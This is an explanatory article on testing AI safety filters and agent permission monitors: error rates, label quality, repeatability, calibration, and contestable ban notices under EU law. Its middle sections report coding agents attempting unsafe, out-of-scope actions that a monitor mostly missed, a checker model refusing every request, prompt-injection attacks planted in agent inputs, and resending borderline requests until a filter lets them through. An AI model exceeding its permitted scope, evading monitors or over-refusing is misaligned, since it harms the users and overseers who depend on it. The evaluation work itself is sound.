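A low error rate per action can also produce a much higher error rate per session. If each session had about 26 checked actions and errors were independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% per action would by itself produce a block in 10% of sessions. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". Without labels for those blocks, nobody can tell how many were correct.

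### The rule of three

When a test finds no errors at all, the upper bound is easy to work out. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

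The *rule of three* implies that a filter with no errors on 300 harmless cases has a false positive rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. The rate may be much lower, but 300 cases are too few to show that.

For a filter that may wrongly flag at most 1 harmless user in 237,000, this rule gives the earlier figure of 711,000 harmless cases (3 × 237,000). If the filter wrongly flags one of them, the test needs about 1.1 million cases.

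Reviewers need to label only the users the filter flags, because nearly everyone else is harmless. But at error rates this low, the test result depends on the reviewers' accuracy as much as the filter's. With 1 violator in 10,000, a random sample of 711,000 users contains about 71 violators, and a filter that catches 80% of them flags about 57. If reviewers mistake one of those 57 for a harmless person, that user counts as a false positive and the filter fails the test.

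The rule also requires independent cases. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack Claude models with instructions planted in material the models were reading. With auto mode on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three models. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be below 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If a scenario nearly always ends the same way, there are only about 72 independent cases and the bound is 4%. The result is also weak evidence about the filter, because similar attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models with no filter.

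### When the labels are wrong

Every figure so far depends on the reference labels, and people who label the same material often disagree. Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Bias and Reliability in AI Safety Assessment*, analysed 36,400 safety ratings of AI-generated conversations and found that Asian raters had a detection rate of 39.1%, compared with 28.7% for white raters. In their simulations, diverse teams of eight to ten people reached a reliability of 70% or more, while smaller, homogeneous teams reached 62%. The teams differed in both size and diversity, so the comparison doesn't show which matters more. Either way, one person's opinion is a poor reference label. Most companies couldn't afford ten labellers for every case, but they could use three and add more when those three disagree.

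Public test sets can be wrong on a large scale. HaloGuard is a classifier that screens prompts before they reach an AI model. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), its developers' technical report, gives a miss rate of 9.5% and a false positive rate of 4.3% for the smaller of its two versions on English test sets. The developers, at a company called Astroware AI, then re-examined 1,420 apparent errors against their own written policy:

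| Verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong and the filter was right | 731 | 51.5% |
| The filter was wrong | 648 | 45.6% |
| Too ambiguous to settle | 41 | 2.9% |

Nearly all the wrong labels were on apparent misses. The test sets labeled "Tell me a joke about men" and "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, so allowing them counted as a miss. The developers judged that 77% of the apparent misses they reviewed were label errors, compared with 3% of the apparent false positives. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller version's measured miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

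Calling a joke about men a harmful request is hard to defend, and the developers deserve credit for publishing the uncorrected rates and for accepting nearly all of their false positives as real. But they had an interest in the result because they were judging their own filter's errors, and their review could only improve its measured performance. Astroware re-examined only the cases in which the filter and the label disagreed, so each correction turned an error into a success. The review could not find misses in which the filter and the label both called a harmful prompt safe. If they agreed that 10,000 prompts were safe and 1% of those were harmful, there would be another 100 misses. The developers describe their corrected figures as conservative because they didn't review every failure, but that holds only if hidden misses are rare.

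Some of the disputed labels also reflect differences of policy more than mistakes. One test set labelled a request for a stand-up routine about women as harmful. Astroware's policy allows such a request, but another company's might not. A developer who borrows a public test set should relabel it under the filter's own policy before the test, instead of arguing about the failures afterwards. If labels still need to be re-examined, outsiders should do it, using a mixture of disputed and undisputed cases, without seeing the filter's answer or the original label.

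One otherwise careful report gives the English false positive rate of HaloGuard's larger version as 4.7% in one place, 3.5% in another and 2.4% in a third. The figures may come from different versions or test sets. Reports should state both beside each rate so that readers know which figure to use.

### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) was the first independent evaluation of auto mode. The researchers wrote a set of 128 requests, called AmPermBench, for routine maintenance such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting a faulty service. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they could affect and how much damage a mistake could do. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent was allowed to change. While working on these requests, Claude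 Code attempted 253 actions that would have changed something.

| | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 27 | 22 |
| Auto mode allowed | 115 | 89 |
| Total | 142 | 111 |

The miss rate is 115 in 142, or 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. The false positive rate is 22 in 111, or 19.8%. Both rates are far higher than Anthropic's, but Ji and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly. Anthropic's 52 violations were accidents in ordinary work, whereas AmPermBench deliberately combines vague requests with permitted and forbidden items that closely resemble each other.

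The denominators also differ. Of the 253 actions, 93 were routine ones that auto mode allows without running the classifier, and 51 of those were unsafe, so they count as misses. Among the 160 actions the classifier evaluated, it missed 64 of 91 unsafe ones (70.3%) and blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Someone deciding whether to rely on auto mode needs the figures for all 253 actions, because they describe the protection a user gets, while a developer improving the classifier needs the figures for the 160.

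Labeling errors probably don't change the miss rate much. Another model, Claude Opus, labeled each action by whether it stayed within the permitted items. A person checked 50 of these labels and agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues found that reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%. But those six come only from the labels that were checked, and at the same rate about 30 of all 253 would be in dispute. Even if all 30 were safe actions wrongly counted as misses, the miss rate would still be 85 in 112, or 76%.

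The two error rates are more informative together than separately. Auto mode blocked 19% of the unsafe actions and 20% of the safe ones, so on these tasks it did no better than a filter that blocks one in five actions at random.

A follow-up in November explains much of this. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 requests to newer versions of Claude Code and to two other agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They counted only actions that reached each product's checker.

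| Product | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each checker judged only what its own agent had attempted, so these rows can't be used to rank the checkers. They also don't show that auto mode has improved since April. The 54% miss rate should be compared with the 70.3% for actions that reached the classifier, which lies within the 95% interval for 13 misses out of 24 (about 33% to 74%). The agent had also changed and attempted different actions.

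Yang and colleagues also found that for 132 of the 143 unsafe actions, the label depended on a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. One request, for example, asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. According to the reference answer, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but that limit wasn't in the request. When the researchers added a sentence stating the limits and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code missed 2 of the 24, and its false positive rate fell to 2%. Across the three products, miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%.

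So the original test largely measured whether a filter could guess a policy that nobody had given it. This only partly excuses auto mode. Anthropic's instructions tell the classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that policy, the classifier should have stopped the agent from picking files based on a vague request, whoever owned them. It should also have stopped many of the actions that AmPermBench counts as safe. It blocked only some actions of each kind, which doesn't fit either policy.

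Yang and colleagues also tried stronger models as checkers, and one result shows why a miss rate should never be reported without a wrongful-block rate. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the model refused all 197 requests that reached the checker's second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

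Anthropic's figures suggest that the version it tested rarely interrupted ordinary work at Anthropic and stopped most of the overreach that people had noticed. AmPermBench suggests that users who give vague instructions shouldn't count on auto mode to work out what they meant when other people's files and jobs sit next to their own. The follow-up found that spelling out the limits completely helps a great deal, at least on these tasks. No one has published a miss rate for the current version in everyday use.

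### Estimating what the filter missed

Collecting only the violations that people happen to notice will always leave some out. The alternative is to search the traffic that the filter let through. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2024) shows how to do this with a manageable amount of work.

They built a simple keyword filter and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of which human labellers had marked as toxic. The filter's overall accuracy was nearly 95%, yet it caught only about 33,000 of the toxic comments, a miss rate of 67%. On a live service nobody would know the total of 100,000. But a tester could label a random sample of the comments that the filter had left up and find that about 4.1% were toxic. Multiplying 4.1% by the 1.64 million remaining comments gives about 67,000 misses. (Wei and colleagues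 call the 4.1% the "false negative rate", but it is the share of unflagged comments that are violations, which is a very different thing from the miss rate.)

Random sampling requires more labels when violations are rare. Estimating the share of unflagged items that are violations to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,500 labels if the share is 1 in 100 and about 96,000 if it is 1 in 1,000.

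*Stratified sampling* reduces the number of items people have to label. A second classifier scores all the unflagged items, and the tester sorts them into bands by score. People label a random sample from each band. The tester multiplies the share of violations in each sample by the size of its band, then adds up the results to estimate how many violations the filter missed. The tester can take larger samples from the bands where the share of violations is most uncertain. A poor second classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people decide every label. In simulations, the best version of this method reduced the number of labels needed by up to half. For personal attacks on six Reddit forums, the reduction was 15% to 42%.

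Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, also pick the more suspicious items within each band more often and give each of them less weight to compensate. In one test, on a classifier that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, the estimate from 100 labels chosen this way had about a ninth of the average squared error of random sampling. The gains were smaller on most other data, and they can disappear if the suspicion scores are badly wrong.

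Even so, when violations are very rare, these methods can rule out a disastrous miss rate but can't confirm a low one. In the earlier example, the filter missed 20 violators among 995,920 unflagged users. Suppose a tester puts the 10,000 most suspicious of those users in one band, and reviewers check 2,000 of them and find 3 violators, which suggests 15 in the whole band. The reviewers also check 2,000 of the other 985,920 users and find none, so the best estimate is 15 missed violators in total. But by the rule of three, the share of violators in the second band could be as high as 3 in 2,000, or nearly 1,500 people. Lowering that bound to 20 people would take about 148,000 reviews, almost all of them of harmless users' private conversations.

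A company can find a minimum for the miss rate more cheaply from records it already has. A miss is confirmed when a user reports something the filter let through and staff, using the same evidence the filter had, agree that it broke the policy. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, points out that the number of confirmed reports is a lower bound on the number of misses, however few people report. If users' reports had exposed 12 of the missed violators in the example, and the filter had caught 80, the miss rate would be at least 12 in 92, or 13%. Staff sometimes confirm a report wrongly, so the company should allow for some mistakes in the count. A low number of reports doesn't show that the miss rate is low, because users may never have seen the remaining misses.

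### Results for each language and group of users

An average can hide a filter that barely works for some of the people it judges. HaloGuard's developers trained it on 46 languages and published its error rates by language group. These are the figures for the smaller version:

| Language group | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| European languages and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
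| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| South Asian languages such as Hindi and Tamil | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The English figures come from different test sets, so the comparison with English is rough, but the other groups also differ widely from one another. If 95% of a service's harmless prompts were in English and 5% in Hindi, and Hindi had its group's average false positive rate, the overall rate would be about 7.5%. Someone who saw only the overall rate would not know that the filter was flagging two out of three harmless prompts in Hindi.

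Part of the cause is that, for an early version, the developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat an unfamiliar script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Adding harmless translations reduced the problem, but the larger version of HaloGuard still flags 60.7% of harmless prompts in the South Asian group.

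A user's job can affect a filter's error rate as much as their language does. In AmPermBench, auto mode blocked 9.2% of safe actions in low-risk settings such as test systems, but 34.8% in high-risk ones such as live systems. An engineer who looks after live systems would therefore have safe actions blocked much more often than the overall average. The intervals are wide, 3% to 17% and 21% to 49%, but they don't overlap.

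Each group needs enough test cases of its own. By the rule of three, showing that a filter's false positive rate is below 1% in one language takes 300 harmless cases in that language without an error, or 13,800 cases for 46 languages. A company that tests this many groups should also expect a few bad results by chance, and retest those groups on fresh cases before drawing conclusions.

Groups defined by occupation are harder to test because a company seldom knows what its users do for work. It could start with users who have disclosed their occupation, such as the professionals who apply to Anthropic for adjusted safeguards, and use their ordinary requests as harmless test cases, with their permission. If a company has no test results for a language, it can still let the filter refer cases to a reviewer who reads that language, but it has no basis for letting the filter ban anyone.

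## Testing whether results can be repeated

A measured error rate is useful only if the filter keeps behaving as it did in the test. PCAST therefore required repeatability and reproducibility as well as accuracy. For a safety filter, there are four things to check, each with its own test.

| Question | Test | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the filter give the same answer twice? | Run the same cases several times | Flip rate |
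| Does a harmless rewording change the answer? | Reword the policy or the message without changing its meaning | Flip rate, minus the flip rate for identical reruns |
| Does a new version agree with the old one? | Run both on the same labelled cases | Number of cases that changed in each direction |
| Do different filters agree? | Run them on the same cases | Cohen's kappa |

Suppose a filter judges 1,000 cases three times each. It gives the same answer every time on 970 cases and splits two to one on the other 30. The three runs of each case form three pairs, and two of those pairs disagree when the answers split two to one. The *flip rate*, the share of pairs that disagree, is (30 × 2) / (1,000 × 3), or 2%. Some studies instead report the share of cases with any disagreement, which is 3% here. That share rises with the number of runs, so it can't be compared with a flip rate.

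*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two filters agree beyond chance. Suppose two filters each flag 100 of the 1,000 cases, with 60 cases in common. They agree on these 60 and on the 860 that neither flags, or 92% of the total. Two filters that each flagged 100 cases at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raw agreement is misleading when flags are rare, because two filters that each flagged a random 1% of users would agree 98% of the time.

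### Why identical input can get different answers

Many filters are language models, which write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, often partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested a small chat model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 876 harmful prompts under 20 configurations, varying the temperature and the random seed. For 32% of the prompts, the model refused in some configurations but not in others. When only the seed varied, the share of such prompts rose from 5.1% at the lowest temperature to 23.6% at the highest.

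A filter doesn't need variety, so a company can remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Some variation remains even then, and *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the order in which the chips add numbers depends on the size of the batch. A message can therefore get a slightly different score depending on how busy the server is. The difference is usually too small to matter, but it can change the outcome when two options are nearly tied. If the filter reasons in writing before it answers, one changed word can also change the rest of its reasoning.

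Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured this effect on refusals by three small models. Automated scoring suggested that changing the batch altered 0.51% of the safety results. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were genuine, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Kadadekar then reran 55 cases that had looked sensitive to the batch. Of these, 22 flipped with ordinary software and none flipped with software that fixes the order of addition.

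Commercial services can be much less stable. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) used five language models to judge whether an AI agent had broken a safety policy. Across reruns of identical prompts at temperature zero, the flip rate ranged from 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.8% for GPT-5.4 mini. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) found rates from 0.13% to 9.7% among models that compared the quality of two answers, a different task from filtering. Neither study isolated the cause.

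Ayyagari's main judge changed about 5% of its verdicts between runs, yet its ranking of the ten models it judged hardly moved. A filter's overall error rate can likewise hold steady while individual users get different answers. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, ran moderation filters five times each and found that accuracy varied by less than one percentage point, which they call negligible. That is good evidence that one run is enough to measure accuracy, but it doesn't show how often individual verdicts changed, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.

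Changes in verdict between runs seem to be concentrated near the threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a commercial model changed its verdict on about 3% of one set of cases over five runs, and its average probability in all of those cases was within 0.1 of 0.5. A company should therefore not let one run decide a ban when the score is close to the threshold. Borderline cases also help people get past the filter by resending a request. If the filter blocks a request 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, someone who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting it through at least once.

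Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Five runs are enough to estimate an overall flip rate, but not to show that a particular decision is stable. If the filter's decision on a case flips one time in ten, all five runs would still agree 59% of the time.

Removing the numerical variation slows the model down. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, processed 24% to 36% less text in a given time in its repeatable mode. In one test, a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed a batch of 11 requests by 56%. Their own system redoes the calculation in a fixed order only for the requests that need it, and the slowdown in the same test was about 2%. A company could reasonably accept this slowdown for decisions it may have to defend, such as bans. Everyone who sends the same message would then get the same answer, but that answer would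 be no more likely to be right.

### Rewording the policy or the message

Weng and colleagues also rewrote the safety policy in ways that three annotators agreed did not change its meaning. Moving the exceptions into a section at the front changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that change even when the policy stays the same. GPT-5.4 mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each rewrite, but it also changed 6.8% when nothing was altered, so the rewrites explain little of the change. The most capable model they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed no extra changes from these rewrites.

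Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number or a note about a review committee, changed between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of those verdicts would have changed without the added details, but administrators should still assume that even minor edits to a policy may change how the filter behaves.

A filter that ignored its policy would pass any test that only reworded the policy, so the tester also needs a rewrite that changes the meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all of them from unsafe to safe, as they should.

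The wording of a user's message can matter just as much. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) found that moving the phrase "credit card details" within a request could reverse a filter's decision.

### Comparing versions

Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. Most filters caught nearly the same share of harmful prompts, and most of the larger differences came from changes to the researchers' own test software. But the false positive rate of Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%, probably because the vendor had updated it. GPT-5.2 caught 4.3 percentage points fewer harmful prompts, and the researchers couldn't identify why. The software around a model may change even when the model's name stays the same.

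On the 300 harmless prompts in that test, Lakera Guard's increase amounts to 13 more false positives. Whether this could be luck in the choice of prompts depends on how many results changed in each direction. *McNemar's test* uses only the results that changed, and gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if both directions were equally likely. If 13 prompts became false positives and none stopped being one, the probability is about 1 in 4,000. If 43 became false positives and 30 stopped being one, it is about 1 in 6, so the increase could easily be chance. But the new version would then have classified 73 of the 300 prompts differently, so a company should report both counts as well as the change in the rate.

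### Replacing one filter with another

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests filters on the same cases from seven public test sets. It uses about 200 cases from each set, half of them harmful. Hu left out the set on everyday morality when scoring four dedicated filters, because such filters aren't built for it. The rates below are averages over the other six sets.

| Filter | False positive rate | Miss rate |
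|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

Llama Guard and Aegis have almost the same accuracy when half the cases are harmful, at about 80% and 82%. But if a company that checks a million messages a day, almost all of them harmless, replaced Llama Guard with Aegis, its false positives would rise from about 48,000 a day to about 187,000.

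Part of the difference comes from policy. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of its misses are things it was not meant to catch. WildGuard and Aegis also had an advantage, because each one's training data overlapped with one test set. The table is therefore a poor guide to which filter is best, but it does show that one filter's test results are of little use for predicting another's.

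Even filters with nearly identical error rates can make different mistakes. In the test by Waibl and colleagues, two general-purpose models, gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B, caught 93.5% and 92.9% of 1,100 harmful prompts. But gpt-oss-120b caught 54 prompts that Ministral 3B missed, and missed 50 that Ministral 3B caught. The models agreed on 91% of the prompts, but their kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only about 0.25. Before switching filters, a company should run both on the same live traffic, let only the old one act, and have people review the cases where the filters disagree.

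### Calibration

Many filters attach a confidence to each verdict, and in a well-calibrated filter, verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error*. To compute it, evaluators sort the verdicts into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of verdicts in its band. Suppose one band has 600 verdicts with an average confidence of 95%, of which 85% are right, and another has 400 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 65% are right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

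Lek and colleagues found that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, two of the most accurate filters they tested, had less reliable confidence scores than their own filter, LLaDA-Guard. Qwen3Guard's expected calibration error was 0.138, compared with 0.088 for LLaDA-Guard. Hu used different test sets and measured an error of 0.092 for WildGuard, among the better results for the four dedicated filters. Calibration evidently depends on the test data as well as the filter, so a company has to measure it on its own traffic.

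This matters most when a reviewer sees the score, because it can sway their judgement. A score of "97%" will probably make the review worse if the filter is right only 80% of the time when it gives that score. Lek and colleagues therefore also counted the wrong verdicts with a confidence above 90%, which is a useful figure to give reviewers.

The average calibration error can also hide the error that matters to a reviewer. Hu found that Llama 3.1 8B, used as a filter, had a calibration error of 0.03 on harmful cases and 0.73 on harmless ones, because it confidently flagged nearly everything. Reviewers mostly see flagged cases, so a company should check calibration on those cases alone.

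Calibration, like precision, depends on the base rate. Suppose a filter is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are violations. A score of 99% then means that violations are 99 times as likely as harmless cases to get that score. If only 1 case in 1,000 on the live service is a violation, there are 999 harmless cases for each violation, so a case with this score has a 99 / (99 + 999), or about 9%, chance of being a violation.

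Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. Hu adjusted the scores of six general-purpose models with a single number for each, fitted on labelled cases, and their calibration errors fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The adjustment doesn't change which cases score above 50% or how the filter ranks them, so it can't fix a bad ranking. But it changes which cases score above 90%, so a company that bans at 90% has to reset its threshold afterwards.

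### Gates that a poor detector can pass

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tried to turn courtroom standards into a pass mark for software. They tested three ways of watermarking AI-generated text, which means leaving a statistical pattern in the choice of words that a detector can find later. Each method could earn up to 60 points on twelve criteria, such as robustness, peer review and documentation, and needed 40 to be conditionally ready for court. It also had to pass three gates, whatever its score:

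- its false positive and miss rates are documented, and others can compute them independently;
- attempts to remove the watermark raise the detection score less than 20% of the time;
- its results are repeatable.

| Method | Score out of 60 | Gates | Misses on unaltered text | Detected watermarks lost after paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | 37 | All passed | 70% | 100% |
| Unigram | 40 | All passed | 83% | 100% |
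| SynthID-Text | 35 | All passed | 80% | 98.3% |

Unigram missed the most watermarks but was the only method to reach the pass mark. Tamim and Khan say this shows the limits of scoring by points. The detectors were repeatable, since a second run with the same random seed gave identical results, but they missed most of the watermarks both times. Moving SynthID-Text's threshold by 10% changed 93.6% of its verdicts.

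The miss rates come from 30 texts per method and may be higher than in normal use, because each text was only 50 tokens long and gave the detector little evidence. Tamim and Khan also tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text, not the one Google runs. The scoring system is still flawed, because it passed a detector that had failed on the test's own data.

It is sensible to require that a safety filter have known error rates and repeatable results, but both requirements need limits. Without them, a filter that never flagged anything would pass, because its miss rate is known to be 100% and its results never change. The upper bounds on the false positive and miss rates should be below what the company can tolerate for the consequence in question. Rerunning cases with the same random seed is too easy a test of repeatability, because it fixes one of the things that vary in practice. The company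 should rerun cases on the live system, at busy and quiet times, and set a maximum for the share of cases whose result changes between runs.

The gate on removal attempts doesn't suit safety filters, because disguising a request for malware is itself suspicious and may well justify a higher score than a plain request would get. A better third gate would limit how often a filter's decision changes when a request is harmlessly reworded.

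### Retesting and keeping records

A company should retest whenever it changes the model, the instructions, the policy or the threshold, though not always with the full set of tests. If it has kept the scores from the last test, it can calculate the error rates at a new threshold without running the filter again. If it rewords the policy, it should rerun the filter on the same cases, and if the policy's meaning has changed, those cases also need new reference labels. A new model requires the full set of tests, including calibration. Because vendors can change a filter without notice, the company should also run a fixed set of cases on a schedule, perhaps weekly, and investigate if more answers change than the usual flip rate explains.

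To rerun a decision later, the company needs the filter's exact input, including any earlier messages, along with the model version, instructions, policy, threshold, settings, score and date. It is easy to forget one of these. For example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the vendor's latest version for its main runs and did not log which version was used.

Even with a complete record, a company may not be able to reproduce the score exactly. *DiFR* (2025) explains that an exact match requires the same model, software and type of chip, and calculations that don't depend on the batch. If any of these has changed, the company can run the case many times and see how often the filter flags it. A flag that recurs in all 50 of 50 runs is at least stable, but one that recurs in only 28 should not have closed an account by itself. Vendors also retire models, and Waibl and colleagues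 lost access to one before they could repeat their tests. A company that bans people based on a vendor's model should get a commitment that the version will stay available for as long as users can appeal.

Keeping these records can intrude on users' privacy, because the input may be a private conversation and most people a filter flags may be harmless. The records needed depend on the consequence. For messages that the filter allows, the company could keep only totals and a small, protected sample for estimating misses. For an ordinary block, the version, score and threshold are probably enough. A ban or a report to the police justifies keeping the full input until the time for an appeal or legal proceedings has passed, with access limited to those handling the case. In the earlier example, the company would keep the conversations of at most the 4,080 flagged users out of the million.

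Hashes can reduce what the company has to store. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Tamim and Khan recorded hashes at every stage of their experiment to show that nobody had altered the data. A company could delete a blocked message, keep its hash, and later check whether a copy supplied by the user is the one the filter judged. This method fails if the user has no copy. It also protects short messages poorly, because anyone with the hash can try likely messages until one matches. The company therefore still needs the text itself for bans.

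## Giving reasons a flagged person can contest

A company can use its records to rerun a decision, but the person it banned cannot see those records. If the company tells them too little about the decision, they cannot point out a mistake.

The word "explanation" can mean any of three things here:

- **Grounds**: the rule the company thinks the user broke, and the evidence for it.
- **Mechanism**: how the filter turned that evidence into a score.
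- **Reliability**: how often the filter is right in cases like this one.

A flagged user mostly needs to know the grounds for the flag. Someone accused of planning a cyberattack can answer "those were job applicants' résumés" only if they know which messages the company means. A description of the neural network would not help them. The person who decides the appeal needs more information, and an outside auditor needs nearly all of it.

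| | User | Appeal reviewer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The exact rule and the messages or files | The same, plus the whole conversation | A random sample of complete cases |
| Mechanism | Whether software or a person decided, and what would have changed the result | The score, threshold and version, after forming a view of their own | The filter's instructions and change history, and the ability to run test cases |
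| Reliability | One plain figure for decisions of this kind | Precision at this score, and known weaknesses such as a language | All the test results, with the cases and labels |

### One ban, two notices

Suppose a company bans a cybersecurity recruiter who pasted in applicants' résumés and asked for a summary. This notice would be inadequate:

> We have deactivated your account because of activity that violates our Cyber Abuse policy. We made this decision after careful review. You may submit an appeal.

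The recruiter learns the category of the offence but not what they allegedly did. They can only deny doing anything wrong, which a guilty user would also do, so the appeal gives the reviewer nothing new to check.

An adequate notice might read:

> On 14 October 2026 we permanently closed your account in all countries because we believe you broke rule 4.2, which forbids asking for help to break into computer systems without the owner's permission. We relied on three messages you sent on 12 October, copied below. They describe ways into company networks, and we saw no sign that the companies had agreed. An automated filter found the messages, and a member of staff then read the conversation and decided to close the account. When we last rechecked a random sample of closures under this rule, 96 out of 100 were correct. We would have decided differently if you had permission, or if the text described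 someone else's authorised work. If either is true, you can send us anything that shows it. You can appeal until 14 April 2027, and someone who was not involved in this decision will consider your case. You can download your data in the meantime.

Now the recruiter can explain that the text came from résumés and attach the job advertisement. The notice omits the filter's score, its threshold and the words that triggered it, none of which the recruiter needs to contest the flag.

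The offer to download data matters because a banned user may no longer be able to see the conversation. According to Anthropic's support page, banned users can log in to reach an appeal form and export their data, but the export may be restricted depending on the violation. The page lists three general reasons for a ban: repeatedly violating the usage policy, opening an account from an unsupported location, and violating the terms of service. A user who knew only which of these applied would be in much the same position as the recruiter with the first notice.

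### What European law requires

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies when a company that hosts users' content restricts that content, or suspends or closes an account, because the content is illegal or breaks the company's terms. The company must give the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" that includes the facts behind the decision, the rule and why the content breaks it, what part automation played, and how to challenge the decision. The recruiter's first notice would probably fail this requirement because it gives no facts.

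As with the accuracy reports under Article 15, the duty probably covers the removal of a publicly shared conversation but not a refusal in a private chat. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the Act. It is less clear whether the duty covers a ban over private messages. The user provided the messages and the company stores them, but it could argue that it does so only to run the chatbot.

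The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, applies to decisions about people whether or not the company hosts anything. Under Article 22, a company may let software alone make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

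The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. When she asked the credit agency for an explanation, it gave her information showing very good credit, which couldn't have led to the refusal. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula would not satisfy that right, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. For a credit profile, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The recruiter's second notice includes similar information about what would have led to a different decision.

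A refused answer is almost certainly too minor for Article 22. A permanent ban may be serious enough if the user depends on the account for work. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied the article to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts, after finding that Uber's staff had little more than a symbolic role. Whether Article 22 covers a ban therefore depends largely on what the company's reviewers do. Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day in the first half of 2026, and its staff seem unlikely to have read most of those cases. OpenAI's staff read suspected threats of violence before banning anyone, so Article 22 probably doesn't cover those bans unless the reviewers merely approve whatever the filter flags. Even when Article 22 doesn't apply, the user can ask for a copy of their personal data under Article 15, which probably includes any score the filter gave them.

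Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when a human made the decision. The right covers only decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk systems and have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

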